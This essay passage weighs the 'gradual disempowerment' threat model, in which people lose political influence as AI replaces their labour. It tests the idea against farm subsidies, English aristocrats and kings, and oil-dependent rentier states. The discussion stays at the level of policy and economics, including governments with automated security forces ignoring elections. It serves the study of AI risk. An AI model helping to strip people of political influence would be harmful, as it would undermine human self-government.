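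Farmers can often change farm policy, as when European farmers got environmental conditions loosened in 2024. They have been less successful in other areas of policy. American farmers received tens of billions of dollars in compensation for a trade war that they could not prevent. A government might likewise compensate people living on income from AI for the effects of its decisions without giving them a say in those decisions.

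About half the members of New Zealand's cabinets between the 1920s and the 1960s were farmers, according to The Conversation's *The battle for NZ's farming heartland*. The article attributes the later weakening of farmers' position partly to the loss of their exclusive access to the British market in 1973 and partly to the economic reforms of the 1980s. Losing the British market was an economic blow, so this history fits the gradual disempowerment argument better than the record of payments does. Yet New Zealand's farmers have managed to avoid paying for their greenhouse gas emissions.

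People can also receive money without having political power. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many relatives of Saudi princes hold well-paid jobs with little real work, but have almost no political freedom and can lose the jobs if they cause trouble. A government that can stop a payment has power over the people who depend on it. In the 1968 book excerpted by Resources, Clawson called American farming "peculiarly dependent upon government". But American farmers could vote against politicians who threatened their payments, and many had other income.

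Governments may also pay farmers for reasons that have little to do with farmers' power. Bellemare and Carnes (2015) list legislators' own preferences and voters' support for farm protection, as well as lobbying, among the usual explanations for it. If voters were the main reason, farmers did well because a much larger public liked them, and humanity as a whole would have no larger human public to rely on if it lost influence to AI.

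### How farmers differ from people in general

As farmers lost economic weight, governments still depended on other workers to pay the taxes that funded farm support, serve in the army and run the ministries. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this dependence on people is much of what keeps governments responsive, even in democracies. The record of farm support can therefore show how a shrinking group fares while elections and courts work normally, but not whether they would keep working if governments needed hardly anyone.

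Supporting farmers costs everyone else little per person because farmers are few, but supporting most of the population would cost each payer much more. If 90% of people each received $1,000 a year and the other 10% paid for it, each payer would owe $9,000. If the money came from AI profits instead, the cost would fall on the owners of AI companies. They would be few and have a great deal at stake, as farmers do, but this small, well-organised group would be trying to cut the payments.

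Many farmers and their children also found other work. The EU's regular farm workforce shrank by about 3.3% a year over roughly the decade after 2005, according to CAP Reform's *Why farm numbers must continue to fall*. At that rate, it would halve in about 21 years. Those who left no longer needed farm support, and fewer people shared what remained. Real support per farm worker in OECD countries fell by 41%, but it would have fallen by 64% if the number of workers had stayed at its 1986–88 level. If AI replaced people in every kind of work, they would have no other sector to join.

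New jobs might still appear where customers value a human being, such as in care, teaching or live performance. Borretti accepts this but argues that such jobs would give people little leverage, since a strike by podcasters or personal chefs would not stop the economy. On this view, people could have full employment and still lose their influence.

Farm organisations helped farmers keep their influence, partly by giving governments expertise and help in running programmes. AI could supply much of that expertise and help. It would not remove the unions' members or the public's sympathy, so people might keep some of the advantages that farmers had.

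The change would also be much larger. Farming was already a tiny part of rich economies by the late 1980s, whereas payments to labour make up about 60% of American GDP. Governments could replace farmers' lost income with a small share of everyone else's, but they would have no comparable pool of wages to draw on if wages fell across the economy.

### Votes, capital and cheaper transfers

People in general would have some advantages that farmers lacked, including all the votes. If farmers could win support with 2% of the electorate, nearly everyone voting together should be able to win much more.

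However, votes matter only while the people who control the army and police obey the result. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but decide less, since a government with automated security forces would have less to fear from ignoring them. Farmers never faced this situation, because they voted in countries where soldiers and officials could refuse to obey a government that ignored an election.

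People would also own property. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the income from AI would go to the people who owned it. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson thinks the more likely danger is that a small number of owners, executives and officials would hold nearly all the power. He sees little reason why these few would also lose control if the AI systems did what their owners wanted.

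This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose its influence, but it is less reassuring for people with little capital. Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people who entered the transition with few savings could be unable to support themselves afterwards. Farmers, by contrast, often owned land, and government payments raised its value.

Kulveit replied to Davidson that property and taxes both depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson answered that taxation already depends entirely on the state. But today a government that stopped protecting its citizens' property would damage the work and investment that provide its revenue. If AI did the work, the government might lose much less by doing this.

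Economic growth could also make it cheap to support everyone. Suppose a country's output is $80,000 per person a year and the government pays every person $20,000 a year. If AI raised output and the payment stayed the same, the payment's share of output would shrink as follows.

| Output compared with today | Cost of the payment (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| The same | 25 |
| 5 times | 5 |
| 10 times | 2.5 |
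| 50 times | 0.5 |

If output were ten times as high, the payment would be a slightly larger share of GDP than total farm support was in OECD countries in 1986–88. If output were 50 times as high, the share would be about the same as that of farm support now. Governments have maintained support of this size for decades for the benefit of a small minority, so cost alone would be a poor reason to stop the payment.

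A payment that takes 0.5% of GDP also leaves its recipients with a very small share of the economy, unless they own capital. They could live well and still have no influence over how the rest is used, which is relative disempowerment. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud added that people might eventually compete with machines for resources that growth cannot easily supply, such as land or energy. Reserving these for people would then cost more as the economy grew. Duvenaud also granted that people might keep collecting a small share of the income forever.

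### Aristocrats and oil states

Writers on AI have looked for precedents elsewhere. Duvenaud's main one is the English aristocracy, which owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution and had the best political connections. Industry then created vast new wealth, most of which went to other people. Duvenaud believes the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. This weakens the argument that owning capital would protect people, because owning the main asset of the old economy did not bring the aristocrats a large share of the new wealth.

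Landowning aristocrats still dominated Parliament in the 1840s when it repealed the Corn Laws, which had protected the price of their grain. They lost their most valuable form of support while they still held formal power. But they lost influence to other people, and over many decades, so their decline does not show what would happen if people lost influence to AI.

Kings are another of Duvenaud's examples. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, as Kulveit pointed out to Davidson, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. A commenter on the same post objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne after defying Parliament. Monarchy is therefore a poor example of a gradual loss of power, although it shows that someone can keep a title after losing control.

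Economic change can also affect how much the rich fear democracy. *Is Democracy a Fad?* summarises a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Before industrialisation, elites drew their wealth from large estates, where they took much of what farmers grew, so they had a lot to lose from giving farmers political power. Industry brought the two groups' interests closer together. If most income came from data centres that needed few workers, their owners might again have a lot to lose from sharing power.

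Oil-rich states are a closer comparison than farmers, because in those states the government itself needs its citizens less. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people. Drago argues in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies that rely on AI would have similar incentives, and would earn little from educating people whose work they did not need.

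*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes the same comparison but overstates it, claiming that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries, and their governments have long shared oil money with citizens through public jobs and subsidies. Their citizens do, however, have little say in government, so the Gulf monarchies support the argument about influence better than the argument about poverty.

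The effects of oil vary by country. In *The Quality of Political Institutions and the Curse of Natural Resources*, Cabrales and Hauk compared countries and found that natural resources went with lower levels of education and skill where political institutions were weak, and higher levels where they were strong. Duvenaud cites Norway as a country that handled oil well because it already had a strong democracy that could commit to sharing the money. This suggests that institutions built before a windfall can determine who benefits from it. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway cannot show how a democracy would treat citizens it did not need.

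### What each reading of the farm record implies

If farmers kept their influence after losing their economic importance, then influence does not always disappear with economic importance. This would also count against the weaker claim that losing economic importance reduces influence, at least for groups in societies that still need most people. It would suggest that organisation matters a great deal. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* takes a similar view of AI, and questions whether AI companies' own proposals for sharing wealth can work, because people affected by a change usually have to force such bargains on the powerful.

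If world prices, trade talks and budgets explain most of the changes in farm support, we can learn little about influence from the farm record. The case for gradual disempowerment would then depend more on evidence from oil states and from the history of how people won political rights.

If farmers' influence did follow their economic weight down, the record supports the hypothesis, but it also suggests that people would have time to respond, since influence usually took decades to follow. Farmers' economic weight also fell slowly. In the United States, Germany, France and Japan, their share of workers took about three decades to fall from 20% to 5%.

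AI could replace labour much faster than farm jobs disappeared. Whether people would then lose influence sooner depends on why farmers kept theirs for so long as their numbers fell. If party loyalties and electoral districts were the reason, they might protect people for decades even after a sudden loss of work, because they change at their own pace. If farmers kept their influence only because their numbers fell slowly, people replaced by AI would have much less time. The delay between losing work and losing influence was much shorter in Korea, so even farmers were not certain to have a long one.

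Extra time would help only if people used it. Davidson expects that they would see a gradual loss of influence coming and could use AI to respond. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax the use of AI models early, while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens. Farm policy gives some support for acting early, because farmers have found it easier to defend existing programmes than to win new ones.

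Inflation also eroded the payments to farmers, which shows that a programme can shrink without anyone repealing it. An income paid to everyone could keep up with prices and still shrink as a share of GDP. If real GDP grew by 10% a year and the payment rose only with prices, that share would halve in about seven years.
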